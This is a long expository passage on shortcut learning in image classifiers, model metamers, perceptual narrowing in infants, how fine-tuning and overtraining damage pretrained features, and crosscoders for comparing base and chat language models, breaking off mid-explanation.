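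Networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with a rectangle over the lungs blacked out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Simple models given only each patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. A radiology resident with five years of experience, looking at a sample of images without lungs, found 2 of 35 conditions, including an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

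Networks trained on whole images also did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs remained. This is weaker evidence, because lungs alone on a black background look very different from the networks' training images. Some conditions can also be visible outside the lungs, but the resident could use those signs too and almost never found any.

Networks trained on images that excluded the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on 22,004 X-rays from another collection, so most of what they had learned was specific to the original images. Networks trained on whole images scored somewhat higher, between 0.56 and 0.72, but still well below their scores on the original collection.

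Newer models that learn from images and medical text may have the same problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues attached 17 linear probes to successive stages of one such model. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, only the later probes made more confident predictions when a drain was present. This suggests that the model detects drains in its later stages, as it would other localized objects. The evidence is tentative because some drain labels were wrong. The researchers checked five images by eye and found that the labels had missed a drain in three of them.

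### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to add training images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, for networks that mark where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery. Surgeons usually hold their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so a network can learn to mark an area as safe because the instruments and light are there.

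Networks trained on images with instruments pasted in random places changed their markings less when real instruments moved. Agreement between similar video frames improved by 4 percentage points on average and 9 in the worst cases. Separately, training on images with randomly brightened areas reduced from 5% to 1.5% the share of the marked danger zone that could switch to "safe" under different lighting. Neither change made the markings less accurate overall, but they still depended somewhat on the equipment.

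Image generators can make more elaborate changes. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used one to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays. In the four existing models they tested, this also raised the predicted probability of other diseases. Some of these increases were justified, because the generator often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else, but that doesn't explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed predictions about hernias.

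Training a new network on both real and edited images improved its AUC by 3–19% on internal tests, and by 1–11% for five of the six diseases on external ones. It also introduced a milder shortcut in the opposite direction. Because each edit added only one disease, the network predicted a second disease too rarely when one was already present.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to retrain only the readout on data in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. This can work if the earlier layers already represent the true feature, even weakly. The networks Lampinen and colleagues trained kept a usable representation of the hard feature, but their task required that feature. A network that could always rely on the shortcut may never have learned the true feature.

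These remedies all require someone to identify the shortcut first. Masking requires only knowing where the relevant evidence should be, but it can miss a shortcut in the same place. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, and those given the rest of the image did little better than chance, as they should. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks were apparently using the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma.

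## What a trained system can no longer tell apart

A network that detects glaucoma only by the size of the optic disc gives the same answer for any two discs of the same size, even if they differ in other ways. Every useful detector ignores some differences. A system has to ignore angle and lighting to recognize a chair, and the speaker's voice to recognize a spoken word. Ignoring a difference becomes a fault when that difference matters to the people who use the answer, as the difference between two types of lesion matters to a doctor choosing a treatment.

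Metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart, show what the system ignores. Colour screens depend on human metamers. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both cause the same responses in the eye's colour-sensitive cells.

### Making a metamer for a network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with random noise and adjusted it until it caused nearly the same activity at one layer as a natural image or sound. The calculation is like the one in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Each step reduces

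$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ is the layer's activity for the natural input and $A'$ its activity for the adjusted noise. After 24,000 steps, the researchers kept the result only if the two patterns matched far better than those of random pairs of natural inputs, and if the network gave both inputs the same label.

For example, the X-ray detector from the first section has weights of 0.5 on a bright spot and 0.5 on a faint shadow, so a spot of 1 and a shadow of 0.2 give an activity of 0.6. If the noise contains a spot of 0.3 and a shadow of 0.1, the activity starts at 0.2. Each step raises both inputs by the same amount because the weights are equal, and the process stops when the activity reaches 0.6, at a spot of 0.7 and a shadow of 0.5. The shadow is then two and a half times as strong as in the original, although the activity is the same.

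*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this freedom. If an input has $d$ numbers, and small changes to it can move a layer's activity in $r$ independent directions, then the input can change in $d - r$ independent directions with almost no effect on the layer. The X-ray detector has two inputs and one output, so it has one free direction, in which the shadow strengthens and the spot weakens by the same amount. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a layer with 25,088 units leaves at least 125,440 directions free.

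Metamers, different inputs that produce the same response, are unavoidable in any layer much smaller than the input. It matters whether they still look to a person like the originals they match.

### What people see in them

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in each metamer rather than judge whether it looked identical to the original, because people can notice many differences that don't change what an object is. In the main experiments, people saw an image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "chair". In an earlier test of the same kind, people named about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly.

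For all ten standard image networks, people recognized fewer metamers as the layers got deeper. Metamers from the first layers looked much like the original photographs, but those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to the 6% expected from guessing. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. Results were similar for two networks that recognized spoken words. People picked each word from 793 possibilities and did much worse with metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

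Networks that learned without category labels, by representing different crops of the same photograph similarly, also had unrecognizable metamers in their late layers, so training with labels wasn't the cause. A preference for texture wasn't the cause either, since training on images with misleading textures made no difference.

Adversarial training helped more than any other change the researchers tried. At each step, this method finds the small change to an image that most misleads the network, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. It made late-layer metamers more recognizable in every image network tested, though never as recognizable as photographs. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.

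Resistance to misleading changes doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. The two properties are also logically distinct, because a network that resists misleading changes by ignoring differences people can't see may still ignore differences that people see at once.

The experiments are strong evidence that these networks differ from people in which things they treat as equivalent. They don't show how often this causes mistakes in practice, because noise-like images are very unlike a network's normal inputs, and many networks of the same kinds match people's judgments of natural images and sounds well.

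People might also have metamers that nobody else would recognize. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this, because their method requires access to every connection in the system. They doubt that such quirks are inevitable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in artificial neural networks.

### Quirks of a single network

Other networks usually failed to recognize late-layer metamers too. Across all the layers tested, other networks recognized largely the same metamers that people did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, and the task doesn't seem to require ignoring it.

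A second detector for the same X-rays shows why metamers often fail to transfer. If its weights are 0.2 on the spot and 0.8 on the shadow, its activity is 0.36 for the original X-ray and 0.54 for the metamer, so it can distinguish the two X-rays even though the first detector can't.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the quirks of individual networks by matching one image to several networks at once. They switched networks every ten steps so that the image would keep only the differences that all the networks ignored. Other networks recognized an average of 42% of the late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks did well, but groups of transformers, which combine information from across the image, did not. Adversarially trained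 transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

Better recognition doesn't prove that the remaining information is what the task requires, because each added network also adds constraints, and enough constraints force the image back to the original. In the X-ray example, only a spot of 1 and a shadow of 0.2 satisfy both detectors, so no metamer is left. Networks trained on similar photographs may also share a blind spot. Lukas and colleagues judged the images with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so whether people would recognize them remains untested.

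In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used metamers to compare encoding models, which predict a person's brain activity from the features of a trained network. Scientists usually rank such models by how accurately they predict brain activity, but two equally accurate models can ignore different things. The researchers combined 80 networks from 15 families with brain scans of eight people to build 1,280 models of the visual areas V1 and V4. They then made 9,000 metamers, each approximately preserving the predictions of one whole family.

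They scored the change in a model's prediction so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant a change as large as the typical difference between two unrelated images. The average was 0.09 for models in the family that produced the metamer and 0.41 for models in other families. Transfer between two families sometimes depended on which one produced the metamer. For one person's V4, metamers from the VGG family preserved other families' predictions fairly well, while other families' metamers changed VGG's predictions more. The MobileNet family showed the reverse.

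One possible reason is that VGG models register more of the distinctions that other models depend on. But the model families contained between 1 and 15 networks, so some metamers had to satisfy many more constraints than others. The scores are also for predicted brain activity. Ono and colleagues did not measure actual brain responses to the metamers or what people saw in them.

### How far an image can change

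A metamer matches the activity that the original image produces across an entire layer. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) instead looked for images that preserved the response of only one unit, such as the output for "cup", while differing as much as possible from the original at an earlier stage. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, generates a batch of images, keeps those that best meet both goals, and varies them to produce the next batch. It needs only the units' responses, not the connections between them, so researchers could in principle use it on a living brain.

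The changes depended on where the researchers maximized the difference. Maximizing it in the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and in a late layer, the viewpoint or the number of objects. In the main test on pixels, the unit's response fell by about a third, but most of the images still excited the unit more than 99.9% of natural photographs did.

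Twenty-five people then tried to sort such images into 12 categories. They recognized more of the images made from an adversarially trained network than of those made from a standard one. With the adversarially trained network, they did best when the difference was in the pixels and worst when it was in the late layer. With the standard network, they did best when the difference was in the late layer. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network more like people in which simple changes it tolerates, but less so in which abstract changes it tolerates.

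Tausani and colleagues also made metamers from the same photographs and compared how well six standard networks classified the two kinds of image.

| Network that produced the images | Layer | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Middle | 94% | 48% |
| Standard | Late | 31% | 78% |
| Adversarially trained | Middle | 100% | 72% |
| Adversarially trained | Late | 99% | 72% |

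Metamers stay close to the original in the chosen layer, while Stretch-and-Squeeze moves as far from it as possible while preserving the unit's response. Near-perfect scores on metamers can therefore hide disagreements about stimuli further from the original.

The result for the standard network's late layer is less reliable. The researchers found that these metamers were almost as far from their originals (357 units) as two photographs of the same category were from each other (385), so they were poor matches. Stretch-and-Squeeze also produces its images with a generator trained on natural pictures, which may have kept them recognizable.

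### Perceptual narrowing in infants

People also become less sensitive to some differences as they learn. In perceptual narrowing, infants get worse at telling apart things they rarely encounter, often while getting better with familiar ones. According to *Phonological Feature Abstraction Before 6 Months*, infants start to become less sensitive to most foreign vowel distinctions at around 6 months, and the decline for consonants is typically evident by about 10 months. *Toward characterization of perceptual specialization for faces in Multiracial contexts* reports, for example, that infants learning Spanish distinguished a woman producing an English "ba" from another producing "va" at 6 months but not at 11 months.

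Narrowing appears to have a benefit. *Predicting language outcome at birth* describes research in which infants who, at 7 months, were better at telling apart the sounds of their own language later had larger vocabularies, while those who were better with foreign sounds later had smaller ones.

Some apparent losses of discrimination are failures to improve. Between the ages of 6–8 and 10–12 months, American infants get better at telling "la" from "ra". Japanese infants find the distinction hard at both ages, according to *An exploratory fNIRS study on directional asymmetry in segmental discrimination*.

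Brain responses may not narrow as behaviour does. *Speech Processing Development in Infants* followed infants at about 3, 6 and 12 months and found that responses to native and foreign consonants developed similarly. Only one of 14 tests for a difference in development was statistically significant, and that one barely was. This fits Goldstone's caution that older infants may still hear foreign distinctions but ignore them.

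In a classic 2002 study of face perception, 6-month-olds could tell monkey faces apart but 9-month-olds and adults could not. In *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?*, Sorcinelli and Vouloumanos (2018) repeated the adult test with more people. Each person saw a face for five seconds, then saw it again beside a new face of the same species. People tend to look longer at something new, but only if they can tell it's new.

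The 24 adults who saw rhesus monkeys looked at the new face 0.42 seconds longer than at the familiar one, and the 22 who saw Barbary macaques looked 0.24 seconds longer. The differences for human faces were 0.67 and 0.45 seconds. The adults could tell monkey faces apart, though less readily than human faces. The 2002 study had tested only 11 adults, which gave it a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Sorcinelli and Vouloumanos conclude that narrowing of face perception is a refinement and not a loss. But they tested no infants, so their results don't show how the ability changes during the first year.

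### Restoring a distinction

Friendly, Rendall and Trainor (2013), in *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, tried to reverse narrowing for voices. They had previously found that between 6 and 12 months, infants became worse at telling two rhesus monkeys apart by voice. This time, the parents of 24 infants played a recorded story about a monkey family twice a day for two weeks, about three hours in total, just before the infants' first birthday. Whenever a character appeared in the accompanying picture book, the infants heard the calls of one particular monkey.

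The infants then heard calls from monkeys that weren't in the story, and a toy lit up if they turned their heads when the voice changed. They did much better than untrained 12-month-olds and slightly better than untrained 6-month-olds. Since the test voices were new, the infants hadn't simply memorized the ones in the story. But both comparison groups came from the earlier study, and no group heard a similar story without monkey voices, so some of the improvement might come from greater interest in recorded sounds.

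Giving each monkey an identity may have been important. Friendly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which parents showed pictures of monkeys to their infants from the age of 6 months to 9 months. Some parents gave each monkey its own name, others called them all "monkey", and others used no label. Only the infants who heard individual names could still tell new monkeys apart at 9 months. Labels have a similar effect in a network that learns categories.

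### Lost or only unused

Before any training, the 12-month-olds in Friendly and colleagues' comparison group still told the monkey voices apart better than chance, so their ability had weakened but not disappeared. The quick recovery is weaker evidence that the distinction had merely been unused, because infants who had lost it completely might also have relearned it in two weeks.

A better test is whether early experience leaves a trace after years without practice. *Can Infants Perceive and Learn New Information from Extended Reality?* cites research showing that adopted children retain an implicit memory of their birth language even if they were adopted in their first year. But Sorcinelli and Vouloumanos note that adults often struggle with foreign speech sounds despite explicit training, and suggest that narrowing may last longer for speech than for faces. Experts can also miss an unexpected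 object that they would easily see if they were looking for it, but this is a lapse in attention rather than narrowing.

In a network whose signals travel only forwards, which inputs can be told apart depends on the layer. If two inputs cause exactly the same activity at one layer, no later layer can separate them. Neural collapse makes the last hidden layer respond almost identically to inputs of the same class. Early layers usually preserve the differences between such inputs, since people can still recognize metamers made from those layers. Engineers can therefore often recover the differences by training a new readout on an earlier layer. Metamers also match only approximately, so a later stage could in principle amplify the small difference that remains.

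Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may avoid much of this loss by keeping different properties separate instead of discarding the irrelevant ones. If changing the word shifts the activity along one set of directions and changing the speaker shifts it along another, a readout can identify the word and ignore the speaker, while the activity still carries information about the voice. Training a network to identify both the word and the speaker might produce this arrangement, but each network in their study learned a single task.

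## How retraining for a new task can damage good features

Many networks learn tasks one after another. Engineers usually pretrain a network on a large and varied collection of images or text, then train it further on a smaller collection for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning. The network starts fine-tuning with useful feature detectors, but the new training objective doesn't require it to keep them.

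The idea that fine-tuning distorts good features comes largely from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with linear probing, which keeps the features fixed and trains only a new readout. Full fine-tuning usually gave better results on new images similar to the training images, but often gave worse results on images unlike them (out-of-distribution images).

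### Why only part of a feature changes

This happens because of the learning rule from the first section, under which a weight never changes if its input is zero in every training example. But the readout multiplies the whole feature, so changing the readout affects the answer to every input, including kinds that the new data never contained.

Suppose the correct answer is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has produced the right feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. A new readout multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0. In the new training data, $x_2$ is always 0, so the network gets every training example right once $vb_1 = 1$.

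If both parts train at once, $v$ grows at a rate proportional to $b_1$, and $b_1$ grows at a rate proportional to $v$. When the training steps are vanishingly small, a limit known as gradient flow, this keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of −1. Only one pair of positive values satisfies both conditions:

$$b_1 = \sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{5}}{2}} \approx 1.27, \qquad v = \frac{1}{b_1} \approx 0.79$$

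The other weight, $b_2$, is still 1, so the feature has gone from (1, 1) to about (1.27, 1). The readout $v$ has settled at 0.79, which makes the network exact on $x_1$ but gives only 0.79 of the right value on $x_2$. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the output on $x_2$ equals $v$, which rises from 0 and never exceeds 0.79. Training only the readout brings $v$ to 1 and leaves no error on either input.

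Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with many inputs and features. The theorem assumes that:

- the network has two layers and is linear, so it only multiplies and adds
- the training data leave many directions of the input unexplored, and the test inputs vary in those directions
- the pretrained features are close to ideal ones, which work for training and test inputs alike
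- those features respond partly to the unexplored directions
- the readout starts at zero or at random values

Under these conditions, the error of full fine-tuning on the test inputs stays above a fixed amount throughout training. The features for the unexplored directions don't change, so the answers there can be right only if the readout reaches its ideal value. But the readout can't change that much without large changes to the features for the training data, which make the answers wrong there instead. As the pretrained features approach the ideal, the error from training only the readout becomes negligible compared with the error from full fine-tuning.

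The theorem guarantees errors in some unexplored directions, but not all. It also isn't useful if the pretrained features are poor. In that case, full fine-tuning has an advantage on the training distribution because it can correct the features.

### Ten tests with images

Kumar and colleagues trained deep networks on six collections of images and tested them on ten out-of-distribution collections to see whether they behave like the linear ones. In one task, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, while the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. Another task used sketches for training, and photographs, clip art and paintings for testing. A third used satellite images of North America for training and of Africa and Europe for testing.

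They also tried a remedy that follows from the theory, training the readout first and then the whole network. In the worked example, the readout reaches 1 in the first stage, which leaves no error, so the second stage changes nothing. Engineers had used this two-stage method before, but not to protect accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar kinds of image | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds |
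|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three of the ten tests, with gaps of about 18 to 24 points, account for most of the average 7-point gap between the first two methods on unfamiliar images. The gap averaged about 1 point on the other seven, and full fine-tuning did better on two of them, where the test images closely resembled the training images. The largest gap, for the task with sketches, may not be entirely due to distortion, because that training set was small and full fine-tuning did worse there even on new sketches.

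Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the overall result. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images themselves to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the readout alone.

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. In the task with bears and other animals, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar species by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar species by 0.0167. Familiar species moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear theory the features for unexplored directions don't move at all. The results of training the readout first are more convincing. The two distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009, and accuracy on unfamiliar species rose from 77.8% to 82.6%.

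Fine-tuning can also make a network worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Yang et al. (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, report that when a broadly pretrained network trains on a single domain, its features become limited to fewer directions of variation, and it tends to get worse at detecting these inputs. But Harun, Gallardo and Kanan had found that layers with more neural collapse were better at such detection, so losing directions may not always do harm.

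### The right amount of change

Protecting the pretrained features makes sense only if they suit the new task. Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal task with an older pretrained network whose features were worse. This time, full fine-tuning did better than training only the readout, both on familiar species (96% against 92%) and on unfamiliar ones (71% against 66%).

In *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* (the "task head" is the readout), Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) base their reply on cases like this. They argue that pretrained features are rarely ideal for a new task, so some change helps, and the aim should be to control how much the features change.

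A small change to the worked example shows why the best amount can lie between the extremes. Let the correct answer be $y = 1.2x_1 + x_2$, so the pretrained feature (1, 1) is slightly wrong. The new data again vary only in $x_1$, and every method below learns the correct coefficient for $x_1$.

| Training | Multiplier on $x_2$ (should be 1) |
|---|---|
| Readout only | 1.20 |
| Readout until it reaches 0.75, then everything | 1.00 |
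| Everything from the start | 0.89 |

Training the readout to convergence and then training the whole network gives the same 1.20 as training the readout alone, because no error remains to change the feature.

In a real network, Ren and colleagues measure the error that remains when full training begins, which they call the "energy" available to change the features. For each example, the energy is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.5 has an energy of 0.71, and one that gives it 0.9 has an energy of 0.14. The average movement of the features can't exceed a constant times the average energy. This limit is loose, but it explains why the features can change less when the readout is trained for longer first.

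Energy also affects how the features change. If the readout is still random, it changes direction quickly at first and pulls the features in inconsistent directions. If it is partly trained, the features mostly stretch along their existing directions, which separates the classes further without rearranging them. Ren and colleagues tested this by training seven copies of a small network, each with a different amount of readout training beforehand, and then swapping their readouts. Readouts from other copies worked badly in the copies that had little or no readout training beforehand, but were largely interchangeable among the copies that had more.

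In one experiment, researchers adapted a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to a smaller collection called STL10. Stopping the readout's training early gave better final accuracy than skipping or completing it. They measured accuracy on more images from the new task, so the result doesn't show that early stopping also protects accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers also have to find the stopping point by trial and error.

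Medical images probably require larger changes to the network, since one pretrained on everyday photographs may lack the features they need. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that training only the readout gave an AUC of 0.595, the lowest of all the strategies tried and not much better than guessing.

### Adding a feature without spoiling the others

Boursier and Flammarion (2026) show in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that training the readout first only delays the damage if the new task needs a feature the network has never learned. Without that feature, the best readout compensates by giving the old features the wrong weights. Once full training begins, the readout has to change again, and the old features change with it.

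Their solution is to train all the layers at once, but the readout much faster than the features. In the first worked example, a readout that learns ten times as fast as the feature ends at 0.96 instead of 0.79, because most of the adjustment happens in the readout before the feature has changed much.

A network whose existing features change slowly can still learn a new one. The proof relies on a neuron that pretraining left almost unused, with very small weights. Its readout weight is large to compensate, which amplifies the gradient that reaches it. A neuron turns towards a new feature at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a neuron of size 0.1 turns 100 times as fast as one of size 1. The old features hardly move in the meantime. The number of examples required depends on the number of inputs but not on how many features the network already has.

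Boursier and Flammarion tested a network with 20 old features and one new one to learn, using 4,000 examples. Training the readout first distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning. The fast readout and a penalty for moving the features away from their pretrained weights both caused almost no distortion, but they took many more passes through the data to reach their best results.

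The ranking was different in Kumar and colleagues' animal task, where training the readout first beat both a faster readout and explicit penalties. The pretrained features probably already covered what those images required. The toy network also started with its old features exactly right and one neuron idle, so the theory shows what can work but isn't a general recommendation.

A different remedy is to change the training objective gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, minimize a mixture of the old and new objectives,

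$$J = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{new}}$$

and raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 early in the new training. In one test, they repeatedly shuffled the labels of ten kinds of image, so that all the cats might become "ships". Learning the new labels requires only a new readout, yet ordinary training altered the whole network. With the gradual change, the layer just before the readout changed much less, and the network also learned the new labels better.

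In another test, they adapted an ImageNet network to single styles of picture. An abrupt switch quickly destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the old objective alongside the new one for the first 5–25% of training recovered much of that loss and slightly improved accuracy on the new pictures. The method requires access to the old training data or a usable substitute, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

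### When more pretraining makes a model worse

For some language models, longer pretraining makes good features easier for fine-tuning to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The model's developers had saved these copies at many points during pretraining and released them.

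Before fine-tuning, copies pretrained on more text were consistently better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the losses are modest. They did not find it in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens.

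They attribute the decline to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. In models with 15–90 million weights, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary web text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. At first the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so it still gets better even with the noise added. Later this reverses, and further pretraining makes the model with added noise worse.

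A linear network shows how this can happen. It learns its features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes an error of $\sigma^2$, but it also enlarges the weights, and each layer's weights amplify any noise in the other layer. With $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\gamma^2$, the error after adding noise changes by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

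With 50 inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, a feature of strength 3 lowers the error by 6, while a feature of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Weak features learned late in training therefore add more error through sensitivity to noise than they remove.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise. A lower rate reduces the damage, but it may be too low for the model to learn the new task. Even when the researchers chose the best rate for the new task each time, very long pretraining eventually made the model worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks. On two, it made the model worse at the new task itself.

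### Steep valleys and falling learning rates

Several groups tested these claims in 2026, and most of them focused on sharpness. A trained model is sharp if its error rises steeply when its weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

$$\text{increase in the old error} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

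where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance the weights move and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the error in that direction. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage, and doubling the distance quadruples it.

In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed that ordinary pretraining makes models with 20–150 million weights increasingly sensitive to changes in those weights. They then pretrained models with a method that favors flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the error less. At each step, the method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the error most, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. After both models had learned computer code equally well, the error on the original text had risen by 0.1 for the flatter model and 0.5 for the standard one. Before fine-tuning, the flatter model was no better than the standard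 one, and sometimes slightly worse. Adding a short phase of training with the flatter method to a billion-weight model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens reduced the damage from later training in mathematics by 31%. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the learning rate. Engineers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in steeper valleys of the error. If the error is $\frac{1}{2}\kappa w^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\kappa$. Once $\eta\kappa$ exceeds 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't stay in the valley. The curvature can therefore be at most 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, but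 up to 200 at a rate of 0.01.

Rofin and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Its developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Fine-tuning rotated the main directions of the model's activity by about the same angle for every copy tested from the constant phase. Once the rate began to fall, sharpness, rotation and forgetting all rose together. The researchers conclude that the falling rate, not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

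The falling learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves, the rate always fell to zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But longer training also includes more steps at low rates, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared models pretrained at a constant learning rate with the best of six versions whose rate fell. The table gives the difference in average test scores, in points.

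| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The gains are small, but the reversal is consistent, even though the comparison favours the falling learning rate by using its best version for each score. Models with a falling rate were also two to three times as sharp. The experiment supports the link between the learning rate and fine-tuning, but it wasn't designed to show when more text becomes harmful.

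Independent work also supports the finding that sensitivity grows with longer pretraining, at least for language models. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), longer pretraining made small image networks more stable during fine-tuning but could make language models less stable, including OLMo when it was trained to solve math problems.

The drop in performance is avoidable even in a model that has already become sensitive. Patil and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining and found the same decline with ordinary methods. The decline largely disappeared when they changed the objective gradually or mixed some of the original pretraining text into the new data throughout. With one of the two sets of instructions, the copy with the most pretraining gave the best result. Its features were still useful, and the abrupt switch to a narrow task had caused much of the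 decline.

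## What fine-tuning changes inside language models

Test scores can show that fine-tuning damaged a model, but not which features changed. To find out, researchers compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They want to know whether fine-tuning builds new detectors or mainly changes which inputs activate the existing ones and how strongly. Many researchers expect it to reuse existing detectors because it usually takes far less computation than pretraining.

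### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity of one layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has an encoder, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder direction, the pattern of activity that the feature contributes. For an activity pattern $x$, the autoencoder calculates the feature strengths $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

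$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the dictionary to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder uses few features at a time.

As a side effect, the penalty can make the autoencoder underestimate features and miss weak ones. Suppose the activity contains one feature at strength 3, its decoder direction has length 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The total $(3-f)^2 + f$ is lowest at $f = 2.5$, slightly below the true strength. If the true strength is only 0.4, the total is lowest at $f = 0$, so the autoencoder leaves the feature out.

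Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. They then test this interpretation by steering (adding the feature's direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it) and observing how the answers change.

### One dictionary for two models

Two autoencoders trained separately on two models would produce dictionaries whose entries don't match. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both. The two models process the same text, and the crosscoder gives each feature a single strength $f_j$ but a separate decoder direction $d_j$ for each model. Its training minimizes

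$$\lVert x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Here "base" is the pretrained model and "chat" is the version fine-tuned for conversation. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative lengths of their two directions:

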